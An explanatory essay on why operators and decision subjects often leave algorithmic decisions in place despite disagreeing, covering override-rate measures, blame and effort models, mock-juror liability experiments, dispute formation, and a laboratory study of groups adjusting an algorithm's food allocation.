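# Why people leave algorithmic decisions in place when they disagree, and how interface design changes this

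## Overriding, appealing and how reluctance is measured

Software now makes or recommends decisions about loans, welfare benefits, medical care and job applications. The organisations that use it usually let someone change or challenge the result. A caseworker can set aside a risk score, for example, and a refused borrower can ask the bank to look again. People often do neither, even when they believe the result is wrong. Their reluctance matters because many safeguards, including legal rights to human review, depend on someone stepping in when the software errs.

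An alert told Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because she thought the algorithm wasn't accounting for the patient's leukaemia. She could have overridden it with a physician's approval, but she drew the patient's blood anyway, even though this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, recounts her case from a Wall Street Journal article.

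Beebe and the hospital give different accounts of how free she was to override the alert. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and turned out to be wrong. UC Davis said it recommends the protocol but does not require it, and disciplines nurses only for overrides "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse with strong doubts should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician.

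Other nurses report similar uncertainty. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of that group, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union has a stake in the question, and the override figures come from only about 250 nurses. Still, the arrangements for overriding an algorithm evidently differ among nurses.

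Overriding an automated decision means replacing it on one's own authority. Appealing, or contesting, a decision means asking someone else to review and change it. Overriding is mostly open to operators, the people who work with the system, such as nurses, caseworkers and judges, while appealing is mostly open to decision subjects, the people the system makes decisions about. Beebe was an operator, but if she needed a doctor's consent, her only route was close to an appeal.

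Overriding and appealing are both forms of outcome control, a term from research on procedural justice, which studies how fair people find the way a decision is made. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines outcome control as the ability to appeal or modify a decision once it has been made, and tests it with groups who could change an algorithm's division of goods. Process control comes earlier and is influence over the evidence that goes into a decision, how that evidence is presented, and the rules for interpreting it. A tenant who corrects her income before the software ranks housing applicants is using process control. If she can get the ranking changed afterwards, she also has outcome control.

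### Appeal and recourse

A refused borrower can still pursue the loan through recourse or an appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates the two by what the borrower believes about the refusal. In recourse, she accepts the bank's judgment that she would not have repaid. She then changes her circumstances, perhaps by paying off other debts, so that next time she would repay and the bank would approve the loan. In an appeal, she maintains that she would have repaid, and she looks for evidence that should make the bank reverse its decision.

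The distinction affects how researchers should count people who do not appeal. A borrower who pays down her debts and applies again may think the bank was right the first time. Counting her as too reluctant to appeal would overstate the problem.

A refusal can be wrong in two senses. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. One applicant's true salary and debts put her at 85 percent, but the bank has an out-of-date salary figure and its model returns 70. Her refusal breaks the bank's rule, and Freiesleben and colleagues would class it as epistemically incorrect because the bank misjudged the chance of repayment that her true salary and debts imply. The bank's file on a second applicant is accurate and supports an estimate of 70 percent, but he would have repaid. His refusal follows the rule, so it is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect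 because the bank aims to lend to people who repay. The first applicant can appeal by producing a payslip, while the second needs evidence about himself that the model did not use.

People may also object to the rule itself, for instance because they think 80 percent is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues set that objection aside, but a survey that only asks people whether a decision was wrong will count it together with the others.

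### Measuring reluctance

The easiest measure to obtain is the override rate, the share of all automated decisions that people change, which an organisation can usually calculate from its logs. A more informative measure is the override rate under disagreement, the share of decisions people change among those they think are wrong.

A hypothetical operator sees 1,000 decisions, thinks 100 are wrong and changes 20 of those. Her override rate is 2 percent. Her override rate under disagreement is 20 percent, so she leaves in place four of every five decisions she believes are mistaken. The table compares her with two other hypothetical operators who make the same number of changes.

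| Operator | Decisions seen | Thinks wrong | Changes | Override rate | Override rate under disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2% | 20% |
| B | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 100% |
| C | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 2% | 4% |

Operator B rarely disagrees with the system but overrides it every time she does, while operator C thinks half of its decisions are wrong and changes almost none of them. An auditor who has only the log of changes cannot tell the two apart. If operators change only decisions they think are wrong, the override rate is the share of decisions they disagree with multiplied by the override rate under disagreement (for operator A, 10 percent times 20 percent). A low override rate can therefore come from widespread agreement, reluctance to override, or both.

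Most logs record what people did but not what they thought, so they can't show whether someone who left a decision in place agreed with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that operators form an independent judgement before they see the system's recommendation, and that organisations audit a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues for reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers, because a high override rate does not prove that oversight is good. It also warns against judging an appeal process by the number of appeals, since people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change, is similarly limited because it covers only the cases that somebody appealed.

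Laboratory researchers can observe disagreement more directly. Usually, a participant answers a question, sees the system's advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 20 used a step-by-step procedure of this kind. Twenty of the 22 also relied on novices, so the most direct measurements mostly come from people unlike Beebe, who knew her patient and her field.

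*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that this arrangement allows. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant moves to the system's answer. If operator A had written down her own answers first, her agreement fraction would be 98 percent, but her switch fraction would be 80 percent, because she overrode the system in 20 percent of the cases where she disagreed with it.

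Those last two measures do not match perfectly. A participant who switches her answer may have changed her mind, which is a sensible response to good advice, or she may still think the advice is wrong and go along with it. Only the second is reluctance of the kind Beebe described. Recording only a first and a final answer does not separate the two cases, so the experimenter has to ask again afterwards what the participant believes.

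Over-reliance, a related but different measure, means accepting an automated output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behaviour rather than a feeling such as trust. A programmer who accepts insecure code without noticing the flaw has over-relied on the tool, but he had no objection to suppress. A caseworker who leaves in place a decision she thinks is wrong is reluctant to override it, but she has not over-relied on the system if the decision is in fact right.

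For numerical estimates, researchers use a finer measure called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who first guesses that a stranger weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 pounds out of a possible 20, which gives a value of 0.45. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

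Experiments that measure weight on advice also differ from Beebe's situation, because the participant's own answer stands unless she changes it. In many deployed systems, the automated decision is the default, so it stands if the person does nothing. Someone who gives little weight to advice in a laboratory may still leave an automated decision alone at work, where disagreeing takes an extra step.

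### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Some people do act against an algorithm's recommendation when they disagree with it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, whose charge nurse told him to give intravenous fluids to an elderly woman after a sepsis alert. Hart had seen her dialysis catheter and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered a different treatment. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) drew on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they were unlikely to change their decisions to match the scores.

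Experiments have found that people sometimes reject algorithms they would do better to use. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to play an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some participants first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether to be paid a bonus of a dollar per accurate forecast based on their own forecasts or the model's. Those who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. The paper calls this algorithm aversion and attributes it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

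Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported an apparently opposite result. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the same advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. Average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The same team asked researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

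The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to commit in advance to one forecaster for a whole series, often after seeing the model err. Logg and colleagues mostly compared two sources of advice on a single question, with no record of past mistakes, and the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found traces of both patterns among people counting crowds in photographs. As the counting got harder, participants relied more on advice from an algorithm relative to the average guess of other people. When the advice was twice the true number, they also discounted it more heavily if it came from an algorithm than if it came from other people.

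None of these experiments measures how often people override an algorithm's decision when they disagree with it. They show that people have no fixed attitude to algorithms that would explain why an operator leaves a particular decision in place.

### When an override makes things worse

People are sometimes wrong when they disagree with a system, so a low override rate under disagreement is not necessarily a fault. Suppose that operator A's 100 disputed decisions are all yes-or-no questions, and that the system is wrong on 30 of them. If she overrides all 100, she corrects 30 errors and creates 70 new ones. If she overrides only 20, all of them real errors, the number of mistakes falls from 30 to 10. With two options and equally serious errors, overriding improves decisions on average only when the operator is right in more than half of the cases she changes.

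Researchers therefore often measure both kinds of failure. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the participant's first answer differs from the AI's. It defines over-reliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that participants switch to, and under-reliance as the percentage of its right answers that they don't switch to. Because Operator A overrides every decision she disagrees with, she would score zero on over-reliance and 100 percent on under-reliance.

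Experts run this risk too. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average. That average does not establish who is right in a particular case, especially when the operator can see something the software cannot detect, such as a dialysis catheter.

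Some errors also do more harm than others. Untreated sepsis can kill, while an unnecessary blood test usually does modest harm, so a nurse who is 90 percent sure that an alert is false might still be right to draw the blood. Following a mistaken alert was much more dangerous for Hart's patient, because the treatment itself put her at risk.

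## Why a person might leave a decision they disagree with

A nurse who thinks a sepsis alert is false may still follow it. She may doubt her own reading of the patient, or have no time to find a physician who can approve a change. The protocol may go ahead by default unless she intervenes. She may also fear discipline if she is wrong, expect the physician to refuse the change, or want to avoid contradicting a colleague.

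Each reason calls for a different remedy. For example, a shorter override form helps a busy nurse but does little for one who fears discipline. The log entry is the same whatever the reason.

### A simple model of the choice

The model below is an illustration with made-up numbers. An operator who disagrees with a decision overrides it when

qG − (1 − q)(L + R) − E > 0

Here q is her confidence that she is right, from 0 to 1. G is the gain if she is right, and L is the loss if she is wrong. R is the extra blame she would face if she overrode the algorithm and was wrong, and E is the effort of overriding.

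Suppose she is 60 percent confident, G and L are both 100, and E is 5. If overriding the algorithm brings no extra blame, R is 0 and the sum is 60 − 40 − 5 = 15, so she overrides. If R is 50, the sum is 60 − 60 − 5 = −5, so she leaves the decision in place. Her opinion of the decision is the same in both cases, but the extra blame raises the confidence she needs to override it from 52.5 percent to 62 percent.

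A decision subject who is considering an appeal makes a different calculation, because somebody else will decide the outcome. She multiplies the benefit of winning by her believed chance of success and compares the result with the effort of appealing. If winning is worth 400 and the effort is equivalent to a loss of 50, an appeal is justified at a chance of 0.4, where the expected benefit is 160, but not at 0.1, where it is 40. She could give up a strong case because she mistakenly believes that reviewers almost never change decisions.

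In the model, doubt lowers q, and a belief that nothing will change lowers the chance of success. The model has no separate terms for the tendency to keep the default or the reluctance to upset other people, but both would count as further drawbacks of acting. Few people do this arithmetic consciously. The model is useful mainly because it separates explanations that predict different behaviour.

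### Doubt, effort and the default

An algorithm's recommendation is evidence, so it can reasonably make an operator less sure of her own judgment. In the first example, if q falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the sum drops from 15 to −5 even with no blame. Researchers can check for this loss of confidence by asking people how confident they are before and after they see the recommendation. Someone who leaves the decision alone only because of doubt would do the same in private, with a one-click override and no consequences for a mistake.

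Effort works differently because it still matters when the operator has no doubt. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, consider a fixed cost of departing from a recommendation, which applies whether or not the person turns out to be right. This cost can lead a person to follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. In the illustrative model, an operator who is certain has q = 1, so the sum reduces to G − E. A caseworker might therefore leave a one-pound error in a payment if correcting it takes twenty minutes. If effort is the obstacle, she should already be correcting large errors, and she should make more corrections when the form gets shorter.

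People may keep a default to save effort, or because they take it as advice from whoever set it up. They may also treat it as the starting point for counting gains and losses, so that any change feels risky. An experimenter could rule out effort by making each option take one click to choose and varying only which one takes effect when time runs out. Telling participants that a coin toss chose the default would rule out advice as well. If participants still favoured the default, its status as the default would be influencing them.

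McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies, from 2019 and 2022, in which people followed recommendations more closely when they saw them at the outset than when they first made a provisional judgement. The recommendation may have acted as a starting point that pulled decisions toward it, or people who had already worked out an answer may have had better grounds for disagreeing.

### When errors against a recommendation hurt more

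The main contribution of McLaughlin and Spiess is a mathematical model of what they call recommendation-dependent preferences. In one of their examples, a judge must jail a defendant or release him on bail, and an algorithm recommends one or the other before she decides. Each has information the other lacks, since the judge has heard the defendant answer questions in court and the algorithm uses a large database of earlier cases.

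She can make two kinds of mistake. Jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble has a cost, c₁, and releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear has a cost, c₂. A judge who cares only about these costs releases a defendant when

probability of a bad outcome ≤ c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

The model then adds an extra loss, Δ, which the judge suffers only if she releases someone against a recommendation to jail and it goes badly. Whenever the algorithm recommends jail, her rule becomes

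probability of a bad outcome ≤ c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If both losses are 100, the judge would normally release anyone whose risk she puts at 50 percent or less. With an extra loss of 50, her limit falls to 40 percent. She now keeps defendants between 40 and 50 percent in jail, even though she thinks releasing them would be better on balance. The extra loss corresponds to R in the earlier example, with effort set to zero.

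McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why such a loss might exist. The first is institutional. A bad outcome can lead to an audit or a lawsuit, and a doctor or judge who ignored a recommendation has more to explain. The second is psychological. According to prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses weigh 1.5 times as much as gains, an error with a loss of 100 feels like a loss of 150 when the judge made it by going against the recommendation.

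Both reasons lead to the same equation, so choices that fit the model can't show whether a judge fears other people's blame or her own regret. Making decisions anonymous might separate the two, because it should remove most of the fear of blame but leave the regret.

The model predicts that people will follow recommendations more often as the extra loss from blame grows, even if their beliefs stay the same. This effect should be strongest when the operator is uncertain and vanish when she is sure, because she then has no fear of being blamed for an error. The effort of overriding would still discourage her, so researchers could separate effort from blame by studying decisions that operators know are wrong.

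People are also likely to be blamed less for mistakes on the side of caution. A judge who jails someone against the algorithm's advice rarely faces criticism, since nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. Operators are therefore probably more willing to override a recommendation when the alternative is more cautious. Beebe's choice to follow an alert she doubted fits this pattern, because the alert called for a test, which was the cautious option.

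In extreme cases, a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation, because the operator stops using information that only she has. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm could give no recommendation or return "don't know" in borderline cases, so that the operator has nothing to overrule. They also suggest that designers make a recommendation less often if people are especially afraid to overrule it. These are mathematical results, and they assume that operators interpret recommendations correctly. A designer would also need a rough estimate of the extra loss before deciding when to withhold advice.

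### How mock jurors judge doctors who depart from AI advice

Experiments with mock jurors can show whether people blame an operator more for an error made against an algorithm's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

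When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.77 on average and doctors who rejected it scored 3.87. That gap overstates the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, because a doctor who rejected standard advice also gave an unusual dose. The table therefore compares doctors who gave the same dose. It also includes results from *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The differences in the last column are simple subtractions.

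| Participants | Dose the doctor gave | Rating if the AI had recommended that dose | Rating if the AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2020 | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| US adults, 2023 | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
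| German adults, 2023 | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |

In 2020, participants rated doctors 1.22 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose they gave, and another 0.68 points lower for choosing the nonstandard dose. Tobia and colleagues point out that participants judged doctors who followed bad advice from the AI more kindly than doctors who rejected good advice.

By 2023 the US penalty had shrunk to about a third of its earlier size. Attitudes to medical AI may have changed, but the samples and the wording of the question also differed slightly. Among German adults, the difference for the nonstandard dose was small enough to be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians rated the nonstandard dose about three-quarters of a point lower when the AI had recommended the standard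 one. For the standard dose, the AI's advice made no statistically significant difference to their ratings. These experiments did find extra blame, but its size depended on who was judging and what the doctor did.

Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, but a study led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University, with more than 1,300 participants, did. It suggested that people see radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something the AI caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. The study is less direct evidence about overriding than the chemotherapy experiments, because a radiologist can miss an abnormality without disagreeing with the software.

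A follow-up suggests that hospitals can reduce the extra blame. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent for one who had read it twice. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports 282 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, jurors seem to care how carefully a doctor reached her own view as well as whether she agreed with the AI.

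All these studies measured how people judged a doctor, and none measured whether doctors change their behaviour as a result. Real jurors would also hear from expert witnesses. Tacconelli and colleagues think that malpractice law is more likely to influence doctors indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers. Court cases offer little guidance so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

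In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, some doctors discussing psychiatric care were wary of the legal risk if their own assessment departed from an AI recommendation. Clerks in Polish employment offices also feared repercussions. This worry can fade with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in the NHS, radiologists named liability as their main ethical and legal concern before the software arrived. Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable overriding it, reasoning that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed each X-ray in isolation.

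### Why grievances do not become claims

The risk of blame for departing from an algorithm falls mainly on operators. Decision subjects may never object because they don't get as far as deciding that anyone treated them wrongly. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a dispute into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming.

Naming means recognising that an experience has been harmful. Blaming means holding someone else responsible and believing that something might be done about it, and the person then has a grievance. Claiming means taking the grievance to whoever is responsible and asking for a remedy. If the responsible party refuses some or all of the remedy, the claim becomes a dispute. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They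 had to see this as an illness before they could blame an employer or manufacturer, let alone ask for compensation.

When software wrongly cuts a person's benefit, she may not notice, or may assume she filled in the form incorrectly. If she blames the agency, she may still complain only to her sister. Felstiner and colleagues write that most people drop out at these early stages, and that people who blame themselves are less likely to voice a grievance. A borrower who blames herself for being refused a loan could also pay down her debts instead of appealing, even if she has good grounds.

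Suppose an agency wrongly cuts the benefits of 1,000 people. If 400 notice, 200 blame the agency and 50 appeal, the appeal rate is 5 percent among everyone affected but 25 percent among those who blame the agency. A simpler appeal form might help the 150 who blamed the agency and did nothing, but it would not reach the 600 who never noticed the cut. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that reforms which improve access only at the later stages may widen inequality, because they benefit people who have already turned their experience into a dispute.

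The belief that nothing will change may stop someone with a grievance from making a claim, as in the appeal with a 0.1 chance of success. It may also stop her from forming a grievance at all, in which case she might never tell a researcher that she had wanted to appeal. To test for this belief, an agency could tell some people the true reversal rate, keep the procedure the same, and see whether more of them appeal. Another test would be to make appeals almost effortless, because even a small chance of success would then be worth taking. Operators can have the same belief if a supervisor has to approve their overrides and usually refuses.

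News of one success can change many people's minds. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman who explained on a Chicago television programme how she had won damages from the police for strip-searching her over a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. Felstiner and colleagues conclude that her victory had turned shame into outrage. It probably also showed callers that a claim could succeed, so we can't tell from this episode whether self-blame or hopelessness had kept them quiet.

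Reluctance to upset other people is the reason with the least evidence. In a footnote, Felstiner and colleagues mention that scholars usually explain low rates of litigation in East Asian societies by a desire to avoid giving offence, but suggest that people in the United States may instead be unwilling to admit that an adversary has got the better of them. At work, an override might embarrass the colleague who had endorsed the algorithm's answer, and moving one applicant up a waiting list moves another down. An experimenter could vary whether a change would disadvantage anyone else, or whether others would learn who had made it, while guaranteeing that nobody would punish the person responsible. If people overrode the algorithm less often only when doing so could hurt or offend others, fear of blame would not explain the difference.

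These ideas come from a framework that was written long before automated decisions were common and does not measure how much each obstacle matters. Felstiner and colleagues also warn that people find it hard to explain afterwards why they acted or failed to act without being influenced by the outcome. Someone who did not appeal may say that an appeal would have been pointless because that is easier to accept than having missed a deadline. Researchers will get better evidence by following people as they decide, or by changing one obstacle at a time.

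### When leaving the decision alone is reasonable

Leaving a decision in place can be sensible for the operator but bad for the person it affects. In the first example, an operator who faces extra blame of 50 protects herself by doing nothing. Without that blame, the override would have been worth 15, and the person affected loses that benefit. An organisation that wants her to act on her judgement has to reduce the blame, because urging her to be braver does not change this calculation.

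Effort is a better reason to leave a decision in place when the error is small, because correcting trivial mistakes leaves a caseworker less time for serious ones. Self-doubt is a good reason when the operator knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't, but not when she has strong evidence that following it will do serious harm. Tobia and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is extremely confident that standard advice from an AI will injure her patient. Following the advice would give her some legal protection, but they argue that a high enough probability of harm should outweigh that incentive.

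Pressure to follow an algorithm can occasionally improve decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess assume in most of their analysis that the operator and the organisation agree about how serious each kind of error is. If the operator and the organisation disagree, a reluctance to depart from recommendations can bring the operator's choices closer to what the organisation wants. For example, a judge who worries too little about jailing harmless people might release more of them because an algorithm recommends it. However, her decisions then reflect less of what she learned in court, and the pressure helps only if the organisation's priorities are better than hers.

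A long, stressful appeal with little chance of success may not be worth it to the person affected by the decision. Felstiner and colleagues accept that action is not always desirable, although they favour removing the barriers that stop people from making claims. But if the same software has made the same mistake in thousands of cases, an appeal that isn't worth making for one person's own sake could still be worth a great deal to others.

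## A laboratory study of groups that could change an algorithm's allocation

In a 2019 laboratory study by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided food among the members of each group, who could then change the division with a few clicks. Participants took home whatever the final division gave them. The laboratory setting removed many of the obstacles that keep people from overriding an algorithm at work, such as needing a supervisor's approval or risking discipline for a mistake. Five of the 23 groups (22 percent) changed the algorithm's division.

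The project began with a US city office's request for a tool that non-profits could use to share resources such as food donations. The researchers first studied small groups dividing snacks on Spliddit, a public website for splitting rent, chores and goods. Computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and his students at Carnegie Mellon University built the site.

### How the groups divided the food

The 71 participants worked in groups of two to seven. Each group shared out items worth between one and five dollars, such as potato chips, fruit drinks and chocolate bars, and always had more items than people.

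On Spliddit, each person privately divides 1,000 points among the items according to how much she wants each one. Her score for a division is the sum of the points she gave to the items she receives. The algorithm looks for the division with the highest product of everyone's scores, which favours more equal scores. Two scores of 500 have a product of 250,000, while scores of 800 and 200, which also add up to 1,000, have a product of only 160,000.

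*Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) describes Spliddit's divisions as "envy-free up to one good" (EF1). A division that meets this standard can still leave someone with a complaint, because one person may prefer another's share, as long as removing a single item from that share would end the envy.

All groups went through the same three phases. Participants first entered their points without talking to each other, saw who would get what, and rated how fair the result was. They then saw a step-by-step diagram explaining the algorithm's rules and a grid of everyone's points and items, and rated the result again.

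In the last phase, participants gained outcome control. The grid had a column for each person and a row for each item, and highlighted cells showed who had received what. Participants could click a different cell to give an item to someone else, and the interface showed how this would change each person's score. Each participant first had the chance to make a division they considered fair. The group then discussed the result in front of a shared screen, settled on a final division and filled in the survey a third time. Afterwards, researchers interviewed each person alone so that anyone who was unhappy could say so privately.

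### Fairness ratings rose in groups that changed nothing

The survey asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that their own share and the overall result were fair. Lee and colleagues split the answers by participants' initial ratings. The rows for all participants are weighted averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| What participants rated | Initial rating | After seeing the result | After the explanation | After the chance to adjust |
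|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 6 or 7 (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share | 5 or lower (27 people) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share | All participants | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Overall result | 6 or 7 (28 people) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Overall result | 5 or lower (43 people) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
| Overall result | All participants | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

Some of the large rise among people who started with low ratings may have happened anyway, because anyone who gives an unusually low rating once is likely to give a higher one next time. The average ratings for all participants avoid that problem, and they still rose between the explanation and the final survey, by 0.81 for people's own shares and 0.88 for the overall result.

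The explanation had mixed effects. Some people felt better about the result when they saw how much others had wanted the items they received, or that everyone's scores were nearly equal. Others had gotten their first choice and assumed everyone else had too, so they were less satisfied when they saw that someone had a much lower score.

According to Lee and colleagues, all the groups regarded the algorithm's allocation as fair once they had been able to adjust it, whether or not they changed anything. This finding describes the groups as a whole, and some members may still have been unhappy. People who had first given their own share a low rating ended with an average rating of 5.22, just above "somewhat fair". Later experiments on other tasks have also found that people accept decisions more readily when they can change them.

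How much people receive also affects how fair they think a division is. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) found this by giving participants shares of different sizes and asking whether the shares were acceptable. But in the groups that kept the algorithm's result, nobody's share changed, so share size cannot explain why people there came to see the result as fair.

*The Fairness Fair* (2023), an overview of research on how people perceive collective decisions, cites the study as evidence that outcome control improves perceived fairness. The ratings support that reading, but they are weak evidence of how willing people were to use their control. The 22 percent figure is the overall override rate. To calculate the rate among groups that disagreed with their result, we would need to know how many groups thought it was wrong when they decided whether to keep it.

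At the start, 43 participants had doubts about the overall result, rating it 5 or lower. The five groups that made changes had at most 35 members in total, so at least eight of the 43 were in groups that kept the result. Some of them may have thought it "somewhat fair", and the discussion may have persuaded others to accept it.

### Why most groups kept the result

The interviews suggest that some participants kept the result because they came to agree with it, while others felt unable to change it. Seventeen said that trying alternatives had shown them that the algorithm's result might be the best available. Participant 29 found that her changes lowered the total and concluded, "I guess there's not a better way to arrange it."

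Her search could not have turned up a better division by the algorithm's standard, because the algorithm had already picked the one with the highest product of scores. Anyone who tests alternatives only by that standard will always find that the algorithm was right. But a participant could prefer a different standard, and eight people had ideas of fairness that differed from the algorithm's. One of them wanted the gap between the highest and lowest scores to be as small as possible, even if that lowered everyone's score.

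Eleven participants found it difficult to go against the displayed scores. Seven found it hard to express dissatisfaction in the discussion because it seemed inconsistent with the points they had assigned. Participant 35, for example, had not received what she wanted, but everyone could see that she had received the item she had given her second-highest number of points. She found it hard to explain why she was still unhappy. Lee and colleagues call this influence of the numbers a binding effect.

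Participant 35's difficulty also shows how people's own data can count against them. Groups could move items in the grid, but each move was still evaluated using the points people had entered before they saw the result or heard anyone's reasons. Letting people revise their points might have helped her, but the researchers did not test this.

Forty-two participants felt accountable for the result once they saw how their points had led to it, and 12 blamed any unsatisfactory result on the people who had entered the points. "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault," one said. Felstiner and colleagues had argued that people who blame themselves are less likely to voice a grievance. Here, an explanation designed to make the algorithm more transparent seems to have encouraged self-blame.

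Twenty-two other participants used the same grid to discuss how to redistribute the food, often to help whoever had the lowest score. A participant whose group had split its food two, two and one said alternatives would have been harder to find without the grid.

These counts come from interviews in which one person could mention several themes, and Lee and colleagues warn against using them to judge how common each reaction was. The higher count for agreement (17, compared with 11 for reluctance) therefore does not establish that agreement was more common.

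### How displayed scores can block a gift

In Group 19, one participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and the receiver agreed. Another member said the gift would greatly lower the giver's score. The giver was still happy to go ahead, but the comment made the receiver uncomfortable, and the group left the division unchanged.

A hypothetical case shows why a gift that both people agree on can look like a mistake on the screen. Ana has a score of 500 and Ben has 450. Ana's share includes a chocolate bar that she gave 200 points and Ben gave 150. During the discussion, she learns that Ben wants it for his daughter's birthday, and she would like him to have it.

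| | Ana's score | Ben's score | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | 500 | 450 | 950 | 225,000 |
| After the gift | 300 | 600 | 900 | 180,000 |

The gift lowers the total by 50 and the product by 45,000, so it looks worse by both measures. But the points leave out the birthday and Ana's pleasure in giving. Suppose that pleasure is worth 250 points to her. Her score after the gift would then be 550 instead of 300, making the total 1,150 and the product 330,000. So the gift is an improvement if the points cover everything Ana and Ben care about, rather than only the chocolate.

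In Group 19, the gift might even have raised the total, because the receiver valued the item more than the giver did, but a drop in one person's score was enough to stop it. Participant 54, from the same group, objected to dividing things "purely on the basis of numbers" and thought the division should depend on what people wanted.

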